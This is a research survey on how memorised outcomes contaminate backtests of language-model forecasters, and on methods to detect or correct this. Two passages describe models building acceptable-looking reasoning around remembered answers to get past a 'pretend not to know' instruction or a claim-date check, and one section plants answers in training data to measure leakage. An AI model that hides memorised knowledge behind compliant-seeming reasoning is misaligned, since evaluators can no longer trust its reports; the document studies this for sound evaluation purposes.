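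To keep the price out of the runs that were not supposed to have it, Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction-market sites. FABench blocks 14 such sites. This stops the simplest kind of copying. It does not remove odds that a newspaper quoted, or anything in the training text. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, Qwen 3.5 Plus chose its two Champions League finalists largely from betting assessments and a published statistical forecast. It was reasonable to use them, but the answer was then partly somebody else's forecast. (It got one of the two teams right.)

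Paleka and colleagues propose openly giving the model the crowd's forecast and measuring how much the model can improve on it. Alur and colleagues did something close to this with 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. Their system scored 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111, but a weighted average of the two, with about a third of the weight on the system, scored 0.106. Copying the market with some errors would not have improved the average, so the system's forecasts must have contained information that the market price did not. Some of that information could still have come from leaked pages, because pages from after the as-of date also contain information missing from the price.

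## Can a model be told to forget what happened?

Testing a model only on events after its release leaves few events to use. On 1 December 2026, for example, a tester would have only 84 days of events for GPT-6 Astra. If the model could ignore everything it had learned about events after a chosen date, the tester could choose January 2016 and use more than ten years of elections, wars and company results. She could also ask long-range questions without waiting for the answers.

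The simplest approach is to instruct the model to ignore anything it knows from after a chosen date. For example, a tester might ask it to forecast the 2024 US presidential election using only knowledge from before 2023. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, call this *simulated ignorance*, as opposed to the *true ignorance* of a model that has never seen the outcome. The method works only if a model forecasts about as well under simulated ignorance as it would under true ignorance.

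### Simulated ignorance against true ignorance

Li and colleagues compared the two using nine models and resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus tournaments. About 200 of the questions resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs (April 2024), so every model may have seen the answers. Another 276 resolved after the latest cutoff (January 2025), so none had. Each model answered in four ways: with or without an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, and with or without reasoning step by step first. The researchers then calculated

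gap = average Brier score on the later questions − average Brier score on the earlier questions

The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap, whereas one that worked would have closed nearly all of it. It closed 91 percent of the gap on business questions but only 33 percent on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because models are trained on far more text about elections and wars.

The later questions could have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues scored the predictions that Metaculus users made in the first two weeks of each question. The users' scores were 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, a difference of 0.011. With the instruction in place, the gap was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Difficulty could therefore account for less than a fifth of either gap.

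The larger gap for reasoning models is surprising. When they reasoned step by step under the instruction, 98.8 percent of their reasoning did not refer to anything from after the limit, yet the gap was 0.097. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to build acceptable arguments for answers they remember. The reasoning models may instead just remember more, since the three of them included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other six models included one with only 20 billion parameters.

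Some violations were obvious. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100 percent chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratification by the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments, which had not happened by the date limit. In other cases, the text doesn't show whether a forecast used later knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4 percent, after starting from a rough estimate of 10 to 20 percent for such wars. The lower figure could reflect a sensible adjustment or memory of what happened.

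Li and colleagues also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1 has a training cutoff of September 2024 and could not have seen the answers, but DeepSeek-V3.2 has a later cutoff. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that neither model had seen, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so it is not the better forecaster in general.

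However, DeepSeek also had an advantage because it had been trained on more of that autumn's news. Li and colleagues reply that both models were tested at the same distance from the questions' resolution, but the models' training data still differed. The comparison therefore can't show how much of DeepSeek's lead came from fresher knowledge and how much from memorized answers. The lead is still evidence that the instruction failed, since DeepSeek was supposed to use neither.

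DeepSeek's cutoff is also uncertain. Li and colleagues give it as December 2024 in their list of models and January 2025 in this comparison. If the earlier date is right, some of the questions may have resolved after the model's training data ended.

### Why a lower score would not prove forgetting

Economic statistics provide a cleaner test of whether a model follows such an instruction, because it can recall them exactly. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that GPT-4o could give the precise level of the S&P 500 share index on some dates and unemployment rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. They told it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether US economic growth would exceed 2.5 percent in a given quarter. Growth exceeds that rate in about half of quarters. GPT-4o was right for 97.6 percent of quarters through 2010 and 98.0 percent of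 later ones.

The model was right 40 percent of the time for quarters after its real training cutoff, October 2023. That figure is imprecise because few such quarters had passed, but no economist predicts growth with 98 percent accuracy.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that a drop in accuracy would not have shown that the instruction worked. A model that remembers a recession can still answer like a forecaster who did not see it coming. Its answers would look the same as those of a model that had really forgotten, so they can't show the tester how well the model would have forecast without the memory. The same applies to the gap in Li and colleagues' study. A large gap shows that simulated ignorance has failed, but a gap of zero could come from a model that was good at acting ignorant. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests how much a forecast's accuracy depends on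 memory instead of trying to remove the memory.

Some uses of old text don't have this problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task *future-invariant* if knowing what happened later would not change the answer, as with finding the company's name in a 2007 article. Judging whether a 2007 article about house prices is optimistic is not future-invariant, because a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may interpret parts of the article as warnings.

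### Changing only the date

*Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require knowing what a model without later information would forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev told models to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002 except three statistics: an interest rate of 3.0 percent, economic growth of 3.6 percent and inflation of 3.5 percent. The models then had to forecast the interest rate a year ahead. One version of the prompt was dated May 2005, when those were the actual figures, and the other was dated February 2030. A model that followed the instruction would use no other information about either year, so its two forecasts should be about the same.

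Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this for 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, placing the limit three years before each date and collecting 100 forecasts from each version. They also asked for forecasts of inflation and growth. All three models (Kimi K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1) failed on all three statistics. The differences were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When given the November 2008 figures, the models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates under the real date than under the 2030 date, mainly because they identified the start of a recession.

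This shows that the models ignored the limit, but not that they used the outcome. In the answers that Eliseev and Seleznev read, the forbidden knowledge was mostly of events before the forecast date, such as the interest rate cuts leading up to November 2008, which a forecaster at the time would have known about. A second version of the test set the limit at the forecast date, and the models failed again. This time, at least one answer clearly used later information. Qwen3, forecasting from August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

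A model might also react to the date for harmless reasons, such as the season. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the limit at August 2025 and compared forecasts for different future dates. Those forecasts mostly differed much less than the forecasts for real and fake dates did. Passing the test would prove little, though, because forbidden knowledge could affect both versions equally.

### Which knowledge an instruction suppresses

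Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested the instruction on three kinds of knowledge with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. They counted a success when the instruction moved the model's answer towards the one that fit the earlier date.

| Kind of knowledge | Example | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Who is the US president, as of 2022? | 82.5% |
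| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean, as of about 2010? | 70.0% |
| Effects of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place, as of 2018? | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, because nobody in 2018 could have known that a pandemic would delay the games until 2021. The instruction mostly failed on questions of this kind, which are the closest to forecasting.

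Reasoning models did much better on it. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51 percent, compared with 14 percent for DeepSeek-V3. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' result, but a model that remembers the delay can still answer "2020" by working out what people expected in 2018. Forecasting questions rarely have such an obvious expected answer, and memory of the outcome can still push the model's probability up or down.

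Events just after the limit are particularly hard to suppress. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) asked models for the exact dates of unexpected events, such as a shipwreck, but told them that the event was still in the future and that they must not use information from after the limit. It included only events that the model could date correctly without this instruction. GPT-4o gave the true date 38.0 percent of the time when the limit was a week before the event, 9.5 percent when it was a month before and 3.5 percent when it was a year before. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figures were 97.7, 94.4 and 71.7 percent.

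Even when an instruction suppresses an answer, the model may replace it with a poor forecast. Liu and colleagues also asked for the share prices of seven large technology companies a year ahead, and counted answers very close to the true price as leaks. The instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage from 86.6 to 7.2 percent, but the average gap between its answers and human analysts' forecasts rose from about $72 to $491. A competent forecaster who did not know the price would have been much closer to the analysts.

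Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, got better results by having the model state its time limit in a short sentence, then recall relevant facts from before that limit, with their years, before answering. On questions like the Olympics one, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 50.5 to 66.4 percent and Llama 3.3 70B's from 39.0 to 58.6 percent. (The starting rates are higher than in the table because Asai and colleagues selected questions and scored answers differently.) Ordinary step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-4o's rate to 25.1 percent, possibly because it led the model to bring up later events.

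They also asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with limits up to nine years before the event. The two recall steps raised its success rate from 72.0 to 89.5 percent. But the correct answer under the limit was always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 100 percent. Asai and colleagues did not compare the models with ones that truly lacked the knowledge, so their results show that the models followed the limit better, not that their forecasts were realistic.

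### Hiding the names

Another approach is to remove from the prompt whatever would trigger the model's memory. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares. They simulated buying after good news and selling short after bad news, then repeated the simulation with the names of companies and their products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

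Hiding company names from GPT-3.5 raised returns within its training period, though it should have lowered them if the model had been profiting from remembered share prices. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general associations with companies hurt returns more than its memory of prices helped. They call this harm the *distraction effect*. For example, a headline announcing that Google will report earnings tomorrow is neutral, but a model trained on text about Google's good year may classify it as good news. After the training cutoff, the difference in returns with and without names was no longer statistically significant, which suggests that most of the distraction came from information about later events.

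GPT-3.5 may still have had some useful memory of prices despite the higher returns, because the experiment measures only the sum of the two effects. A model can also sometimes recognize a company whose name is hidden. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of companies' earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and for Apple it also gave the correct quarter and year 93.2 percent of the time. It identified the furniture company Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from one passage about production delays and retail orders. Hiding names may work better for headlines, which contain fewer clues than transcripts.

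This approach does not work for most forecasting questions. Nobody can sensibly estimate whether an unnamed candidate will win an election in an unnamed country, and if the tester adds enough background to make the question answerable, the model may recognize the election.

### Subtracting the memory

FinCAD, a method from Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, works on the model's calculations rather than its instructions. Before a model writes each word, it gives every candidate word a score. FinCAD calculates these scores twice: once with the financial data for the day, and once with only the share's name, the date and a prompt designed to bring out memories of what happened. It then combines them:

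adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by 1 point when the model is given the data and by 2 points when it answers from memory. If α is 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0, so the two answers tie. FinCAD raises α on dates when the model's confidence about that share's direction is higher than usual, which may be a sign of memory. Otherwise it sets α to zero.

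Li, Wang and Ma tested this on five large companies, including Nvidia and Apple. For 2010–2020, which the training data covered, FinCAD cut Qwen2.5-14B's returns by 45 percent on average. In 2025, after the training cutoff, FinCAD left the results unchanged for three companies and slightly improved them for the other two. But α was mostly zero in 2025, so FinCAD was barely active, and these results are weak evidence that it removes memory without harming real skill. The lower returns in the earlier period could partly reflect damaged reasoning. When they applied a fixed α to general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, average accuracy fell by at most 1.7 points for four of five models and by 4.3 points for the fifth.

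They also checked whether FinCAD makes a backtest better at ranking models. They ranked eleven models by Sharpe ratio in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, and measured how well the two rankings agreed (1 is perfect agreement).

| Method used in the 2010–2020 backtest | Agreement with the 2025 ranking |
|---|---|
| None | 0.779 |
| FinCAD | 0.846 |
| Hiding names | 0.547 |
| Stronger instruction | 0.482 |

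The two simpler methods made the backtest a worse guide to later performance. FinCAD's improvement disappears when Qwen2.5-14B is left out, and it depends on a single later year. Li, Wang and Ma say FinCAD only partly removes the model's memory. It also needs the model's scores for each word, which many closed models do not provide, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

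### Checking the date of each claim

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, check the model's reasoning instead. They split it into claims and look up when each one first became public. They estimate each claim's influence by showing the model different combinations of claims and seeing how the forecast changes. If three claims have influences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the second became public after the as-of date, the leaked share is 30 percent.

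Their forecasting system, TimeSPEC, uses the same kind of check to prevent leaks. It drafts a forecast with date-limited search, removes claims that are too recent, searches again for replacements, and then makes the final forecast from the approved claims only. On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' training cutoffs, TimeSPEC reduced the leaked share from 13.1 percent with date-limited search alone to 1.8 percent for Qwen3.5-35B, and from 4.7 to 0.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. The Brier scores rose by only 0.015 for Qwen and 0.003 for Claude.

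The leaks may have mattered little. But the model that makes the final forecast still has the outcome in its weights, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks this memory rather than removing it. A model that remembers who won an election could also choose, from the many true facts available beforehand, the ones that pointed to the winner, and every claim would pass the date check. Li and colleagues' reasoning models had already produced forecasts that were too good, even though their reasoning was almost perfectly clean.

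Zhang and colleagues' hardest task was to rank groups of five shares by their returns over the six months from 1 December 2019, a date before anyone could have anticipated the pandemic. Random rankings average 0.5 on their scale. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.704 with only an instruction about the date and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. They describe the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic, but they had no such analyst to compare it with, and 12.2 percent of the influential reasoning still came from after the as-of date. Testing a model whose training data really ended in November 2019 would show how much of the remaining 0.113 above chance was skill.

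## Does a fall in accuracy after the cutoff show memorisation?

Few testers have a model whose training data ended before the events they want to ask about, so they usually take one model and compare its scores on events before and after its published training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier events, they conclude that it remembered the answers. This check is easy to run, and researchers have used it on programming problems, medical cases and news questions. But a model can do worse on later events for other reasons, and testers can't tell from the two scores alone which reason applies.

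### Programming problems before and after September 2021

The check became popular when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That month, Horace He reported that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

*Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a larger scale, with 8,116 problems from Codeforces and more than 800 from Project Euler, a site of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing code. Both sites published some of these problems before September 2021, the training cutoff of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and some after it. Neither model solved any of the 70 or so later problems from Project Euler.

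The researchers also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public code on GitHub. A widely copied problem, along with solutions to it, probably appears many times in a model's training data. Among problems released before the cutoff, GPT-4 did better on those with higher counts, even after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the count increased the odds of success by 4.5 percent on Codeforces and 47.8 percent on Project Euler. For Codeforces problems released after the cutoff, the effect was zero.

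The link between accuracy and a problem's number of copies on GitHub is better evidence of memorisation than a drop in scores, because outdated knowledge would not explain why the link appeared only before the cutoff. But newer problems had less time to spread on GitHub, so their counts may be a poorer measure of popularity. On Project Euler, the link could not have appeared after the cutoff, since a model that fails every problem can't do better on the popular ones. Extra copies also did not help the models recall a problem's title from its number, which is odd if copies strengthened their memory. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a hidden factor.

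*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's success rate on tasks from before and after its training cutoff in four programming languages. The rate fell from 52.0 to 32.8 percent in Java and from 35.8 to 21.6 percent in Scala, but stayed low and steady in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data. If the later tasks had been harder, GPT-4o should have done worse in all four languages. However, it already failed most of the earlier Haskell tasks, so its success rate there had little room to fall.

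### Memory or outdated knowledge?

In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2024) found a similar decline on news questions but explained it differently. Their dataset, Daily Oracle, includes the question about a body in a Detroit trash can. It contains 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. Over those five years, the tested models' average performance fell by 21.55 percent on true/false questions and 11.33 percent on multiple-choice questions.

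The decline was smooth, and it continued even when the models could read recent news articles. Dai and colleagues attribute it to outdated training data and conclude that developers need to keep updating their models. A smooth decline over five years fits that explanation better than memorisation, because memory of outcomes should end at the cutoff. But they report that the decline was steeper around the cutoffs, so memory may have contributed. The questions may have changed too, because in October 2024 the researchers switched to newer models to write them.

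*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives both memorisation and outdated knowledge as explanations for the same decline. The researchers collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and scored 38 models by how well their advice matched that of verified physicians. Thirty-two of the models did worse on cases from after their cutoffs, which the researchers say confirms a widespread risk of contamination, meaning that test cases got into the training data. But giving the models retrieved medical information recovered much of the loss, and the researchers conclude that the models lacked up-to-date knowledge. If the models mainly needed newer information, most of the decline did not come from having memorised the earlier cases.

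### Models that fail the check without having seen the answers

Zhang and Stadie tested the check on questions where it should have found no memorisation. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions, using for each model only those that resolved at least 30 days after its published cutoff. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half and compared how much the model improved on the crowd's Brier score in each. If the published cutoffs are right, no model could have memorised an answer from either half.

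Four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. A tester who mistook the split date for the training cutoff would have concluded that GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had memorized answers.

Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency. What a model knows in December helps much more with an election in February than with one in November, so its forecasts get worse as events get further from the cutoff, even if it has never seen an outcome. An ordinary before-and-after comparison measures only the combined effect of this decline and any loss of memorized answers.

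The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had a gap of only 0.017. It also had the latest cutoff, January 2026, so its questions covered just a few months. When the researchers scored all five models only on questions from March 2026 onwards, the gaps shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap therefore depended more on how long a period the questions covered than on which model answered them.

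They also take this result as support for the published cutoffs, but the support is weak, because GPT-5's gap would shrink in the same way if its training data ran a few months past its published cutoff of September 2024. Any leaked answers would then concern events from late 2024 or early 2025, which a test starting in March 2026 excludes. Recency is still the more likely explanation, since the alternative requires three developers to have published cutoffs that were too early.

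### Why more questions do not settle it

Suppose a model has an average Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on questions from after it. Call the score it would have earned using only legitimate knowledge its *honest loss*. The tester wants to know the inflation, which is how much better memory made the earlier score look:

inflation = honest loss before the cutoff − measured loss before the cutoff

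After the cutoff, the model has no outcomes to remember, so the measured loss of 0.20 is also its loss without memorisation. Before the cutoff, the tester can measure only the 0.14. The inflation is the gap between that figure and the loss the model would have had without remembering any outcomes. If that loss would also have been 0.14, because the model knew more about the earlier period, the inflation is zero. If it would have been 0.20, as it was later, the inflation is 0.06. If it would have been 0.25, because the earlier questions were harder, the inflation is 0.11.

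Zhang and Stadie prove that the scores alone are consistent with any amount of leakage from zero to 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. A Brier score can't exceed 1, so the honest loss on the earlier questions could be anything from 0.14 to 1, and the leakage is that loss minus 0.14. The model's forecasts and the outcomes are the same whichever value is right, so no calculation based on them can identify it. Asking 100,000 questions instead of 500 would measure the 0.14 more precisely but would hardly change the range.

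The top of the range is implausible, because without leakage the model would have a loss of 1 only if it were certain and wrong on every question. A tester could reasonably assume that the model would have done no worse than someone who always answers 50 percent, which scores 0.25. That narrows the range to between zero and 0.11, but it doesn't show whether there was any leakage, and the tester can't confirm the assumption from the scores.

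Accuracy can also stay the same after the cutoff even if the model memorised answers, because the earlier questions may have been harder. If the model's loss is 0.20 in both periods, there may have been no leakage, or memorisation may have lowered its loss on the earlier questions from 0.26 to 0.20.

### How much a partial memory is worth

A model may have only a vague memory of an outcome, for example from an article about the winner's first week in office that never mentions the vote. Zhang and Stadie describe this as a pull on the forecast. If the model's honest forecast is h, the outcome is y (1 or 0), and memory pulls the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, the forecast becomes

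p = (1 − w)h + wy

The distance from the outcome is now (1 − w) times what it was. If b is the honest loss on that question, (h − y)², the new loss is (1 − w)²b. The saving is therefore

b − (1 − w)²b = b(2w − w²)

Suppose an event happens, and the model would have given it a 30 percent chance if it had not memorised the outcome. Its squared-error loss without memorisation would have been (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.

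| Pull towards the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the honest loss saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.490 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.397 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.240 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.123 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

Pulling the forecast halfway to the actual outcome moves it only to 65 percent, which looks like an ordinary forecast. But because the Brier score squares the error, halving the error removes three quarters of the loss.

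Leakage also reduces the loss more when the forecast would otherwise have been further from the outcome. If the model would have given a 90 percent chance to an event that happened, its loss without leakage is only 0.01, and moving the forecast halfway to the outcome reduces that by 0.0075. If it would have given a 30 percent chance, the same halfway move reduces the loss by 0.3675, or 49 times as much. Leakage therefore inflates a score mainly through surprising outcomes that the training text covered well. The share of questions whose answers leaked is a poor measure of this inflation, because ten leaked upsets raise the score far more than ten leaked results that were expected.

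The formula assumes that memorisation always moves the forecast closer to the truth. A model could have memorised something misleading, such as an early report that named the wrong winner.

### Two ways to estimate the honest loss

The tester needs information beyond the model's scores to estimate what its loss on events before the cutoff would have been without memorisation. Zhang and Stadie propose two ways to get it, both borrowed from economics.

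*Regression discontinuity* tests for a sudden jump in loss at the cutoff. A model's legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, so a question that resolves three days after the cutoff should be about as hard as one that resolves three days before it. But memory of outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If the loss rises slowly to 0.15 as the cutoff approaches and is 0.19 just after it, the jump of 0.04 is an estimate of leakage at that date.

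Comparing accuracy just before and just after the cutoff requires an accurate cutoff date, and nothing else that affects accuracy may change suddenly on that date. Even then, the drop can understate memorisation. Web crawlers may have collected little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff, so the model has few of those outcomes to remember. Other outcomes are almost certain before they are official, as when an election follows decisive polls, so the model can also do well just after the cutoff. The comparison works poorly for models whose knowledge fades long before their published cutoff, and Pęzik and colleagues found many such models. It also measures memorisation only near the cutoff, although a model may remember events from two years earlier much better.

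*Difference-in-differences* compares the tested model with a control, a second model that has not seen any of the outcomes. Suppose the control's loss rises from 0.18 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones. The control had no outcomes to remember, so this rise of 0.04 estimates how much harder the later questions were to forecast. The tested model's loss rose by 0.06, from 0.14 to 0.20. The extra 0.02 estimates how much memorisation lowered its loss on the earlier questions, so its corrected loss on those questions is 0.16.

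The control can forecast better or worse than the tested model, because only the changes in score matter. But without leakage, the two models' scores would have to change by the same amount, and this is hard to arrange. A clean control needs a cutoff before the earliest question, so its cutoff is usually further from all the questions than the tested model's, and its knowledge may fade at a different rate. A weak control knows little about either period, so its score barely changes, and the tester mistakes the tested model's fading knowledge for leakage. When the researchers deliberately used GPT-3.5 Turbo as a weak control for Qwen3.5-35B, the estimated inflation rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

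To choose a better control, they compared candidate models' forecasts on later questions whose answers none of the candidates could have seen. They chose GPT-5 because its forecasts were closest to Qwen3.5-35B's. This makes it more plausible that, without memorisation, the two models' scores would change equally between the earlier and later questions. Nobody can check this directly, because the tester doesn't know how Qwen3.5-35B would score on the earlier questions if it hadn't memorised any answers.

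They also asked each question in several wordings and looked for a statistical sign of memorisation in the errors. On real data, the result depended on how they corrected the model's overconfidence, so they do not rely on it.

### Planting the answers

To find out whether these methods work, Zhang and Stadie created a case with a known amount of leakage. They made two copies of a Qwen3.5 base model and trained both further on about 95 million tokens of the same text. They mixed into this text news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions that had resolved before a pretend cutoff of April 2026. They trained one copy on documents that stated the outcomes and the other on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so that the second copy gained background knowledge but no answers.

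They randomly assigned each question a dose of 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its document. The Brier score advantage of the model trained on the outcomes rose with the dose, from about 0.01 with one copy to 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With no copies, the difference was −0.003, indistinguishable from zero. The effect was much larger on hard questions, as the formula predicts. At the highest dose, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

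The formula's predictions fell within the margin of error for seven of the ten groups of questions tested. It predicted too large a benefit for the hardest questions, because planted answers shifted the model's forecast less when they strongly contradicted it. The pull of the planted answers fell from about 0.5 on the easier questions to 0.16 on the hardest. Further training of this kind may differ from ordinary pretraining, but the Hubble models, whose developers trained them from scratch with test questions inserted a known number of times, show a similar pattern. One copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, sixteen copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40 points.

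The researchers then analyzed the two Qwen copies as an outsider would, looking for a jump at the pretend cutoff. The estimated jump was 0.052 in the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 in the other. At a date 120 days earlier, where there should have been no jump, the estimate was −0.014. The method therefore detected the planted leakage at the right date.

But the jump was about twice the true average inflation, which was 0.024 per question. One reason is that 83 percent of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This had little effect on its score before the pretend cutoff, when fewer than one in five events happened. After the cutoff, more than a third of events happened, and leaning towards "no" worsened the Brier score by 0.028. Part of the jump therefore came from worse forecasts after the cutoff, and a tester who subtracted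 the whole jump from a model's score would overcorrect.

The experiment also does not show that the new methods beat a simple before-and-after comparison. That comparison gave a gap of 0.053 for the copy with planted answers and 0.001 for the copy without them, so it would also have identified the right one. The copy without answers had gained useful background knowledge, but this did not cause a false alarm, as recency apparently did in the leading models. A stronger test would plant answers in a model that already shows a gap for reasons other than memorisation.

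### Results for released models

Zhang and Stadie first tried the jump method on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems dated by the contest they appeared in. Other researchers had already documented contamination there, so the method should detect it. Zhang and Stadie compared each model's scores on problems from within 160 days of a given date with the scores of models trained into 2025. Those newer models could have been trained on all the problems, so their scores would not be expected to jump at an older model's cutoff.

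GPT-4o's success rate dropped by an extra 9.0 percentage points at its cutoff, October 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by an extra 9.5 points at its cutoff, April 2024. Neither had a significant drop at any other date tested. If a model either solves or fails each task, and its success rate without memorised solutions is s, then remembering each solution with probability w raises that rate by w(1 − s). A model that solves 40 percent of the problems without memorised solutions would therefore gain 9 points by remembering 15 percent of the solutions.

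GPT-4o's result held up when the researchers compared problems of similar difficulty, but Claude's became borderline. Results for newer models were less consistent. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 had no jump, while DeepSeek-V3 had significant jumps in April and May 2024 but not at its July cutoff. GPT-5's estimate was −11.9 points, a sign that it and the comparison models were not changing in parallel. The method can evidently produce badly wrong estimates when the comparison is poor.

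On forecasting questions, only GPT-5.5 had a significant jump at its own cutoff. The researchers compared its backtested forecasts with live forecasts by GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 on the same questions. Live forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 after 1 December 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is good evidence that something changed at the cutoff, but the size of the change is uncertain. Only 60 of the questions resolved before that date. The researchers also found jumps of up to 0.048 at dates that were not training cutoffs, so chance and changes in the questions can produce a good part of such an effect. When they compared GPT-5.5 with MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7 instead, the jump was 0.034 and no longer significant. Those two models have January 2026 cutoffs and may have memorised some of the same outcomes, which would hide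 leakage in GPT-5.5.

The other tests found no significant leakage. The table also gives the smallest effect each test would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting, which is 2.8 times the standard error of the estimate. The first four rows are estimates of the jump at each model's own cutoff. The other five compare questions from before and after July 2025, using GPT-5 as the control.

| Model | Method | Estimated inflation | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
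|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Jump | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Jump | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | Jump | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | Jump | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Control model | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Control model | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Control model | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | Control model | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | Control model | 0.000 | 0.046 |

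The control removed some apparent leakage. For example, MiniMax-M3 had a significant gap of 0.039 in the simple comparison, but it fell to zero with the control. These results don't show that the models are free of leakage, though. The planted answers inflated scores by 0.024 on average, and every test in the table would usually miss an effect that small. Even the 0.04 gained from sixteen copies of a document is below all nine limits. Leakage of that size still matters, because the Brier scores of leading models can differ by as little as 0.02.

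Some of the tests would also miss much larger leakage if it helped equally on questions from before and after the split date. Qwen3.5-35B has a published cutoff of 2026, with no month given, so its training data may contain answers to questions on both sides of July 2025. If memory improved its scores on both sets by 0.10, the difference between them would not change. Leakage that helps a model can't explain the estimates for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, which are significantly below zero. The control's scores probably fell more than theirs for other reasons, and that would hide leakage.

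### When accuracy does not fall

Researchers often treat steady accuracy as evidence that a model did not memorize the test. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) found no decline on recent exams and concluded there was little sign of contamination. That conclusion is reasonable if the exams are equally hard every year, but an easier recent exam could hide the drop in accuracy that comes from not having memorized the answers.

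*Knowledge Synthesis Review Framework* (2026) tested how accurately models extract information from 60 news and media documents, 27 of them published after the models' cutoffs. Accuracy did not decline on the later documents, which the paper takes as evidence that earlier exposure had not inflated the results. But the paper also says that the later documents were easier to process because they were mostly uniform articles from major outlets. This could have offset any drop in accuracy caused by the models not having seen them in training.

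*LongSocialBench* (2026) found that models did not do consistently better on discussions from 2008 to 2018 than on discussions from early 2026, but says this can't fully rule out contamination. The older discussions came from Stack Exchange and the newer ones from Hacker News, so the two sets differ in source as well as age.

Looking for a sudden drop instead of an overall gap does not necessarily help. *InteractBench* (2026) averages a model's scores on all programming problems from a given year onwards, then moves that starting year forward. It found only gradual changes, but averaging this way can hide a sudden drop. Suppose a model solves 60 percent of problems in each year from 2019 to 2023 and 30 percent in 2024 and 2025, with the same number of problems every year. As the starting year moves from 2019 to 2024, the average falls from 51 percent to 50, 48, 45, 40 and 30, even though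 the yearly success rate fell only once, between 2023 and 2024.

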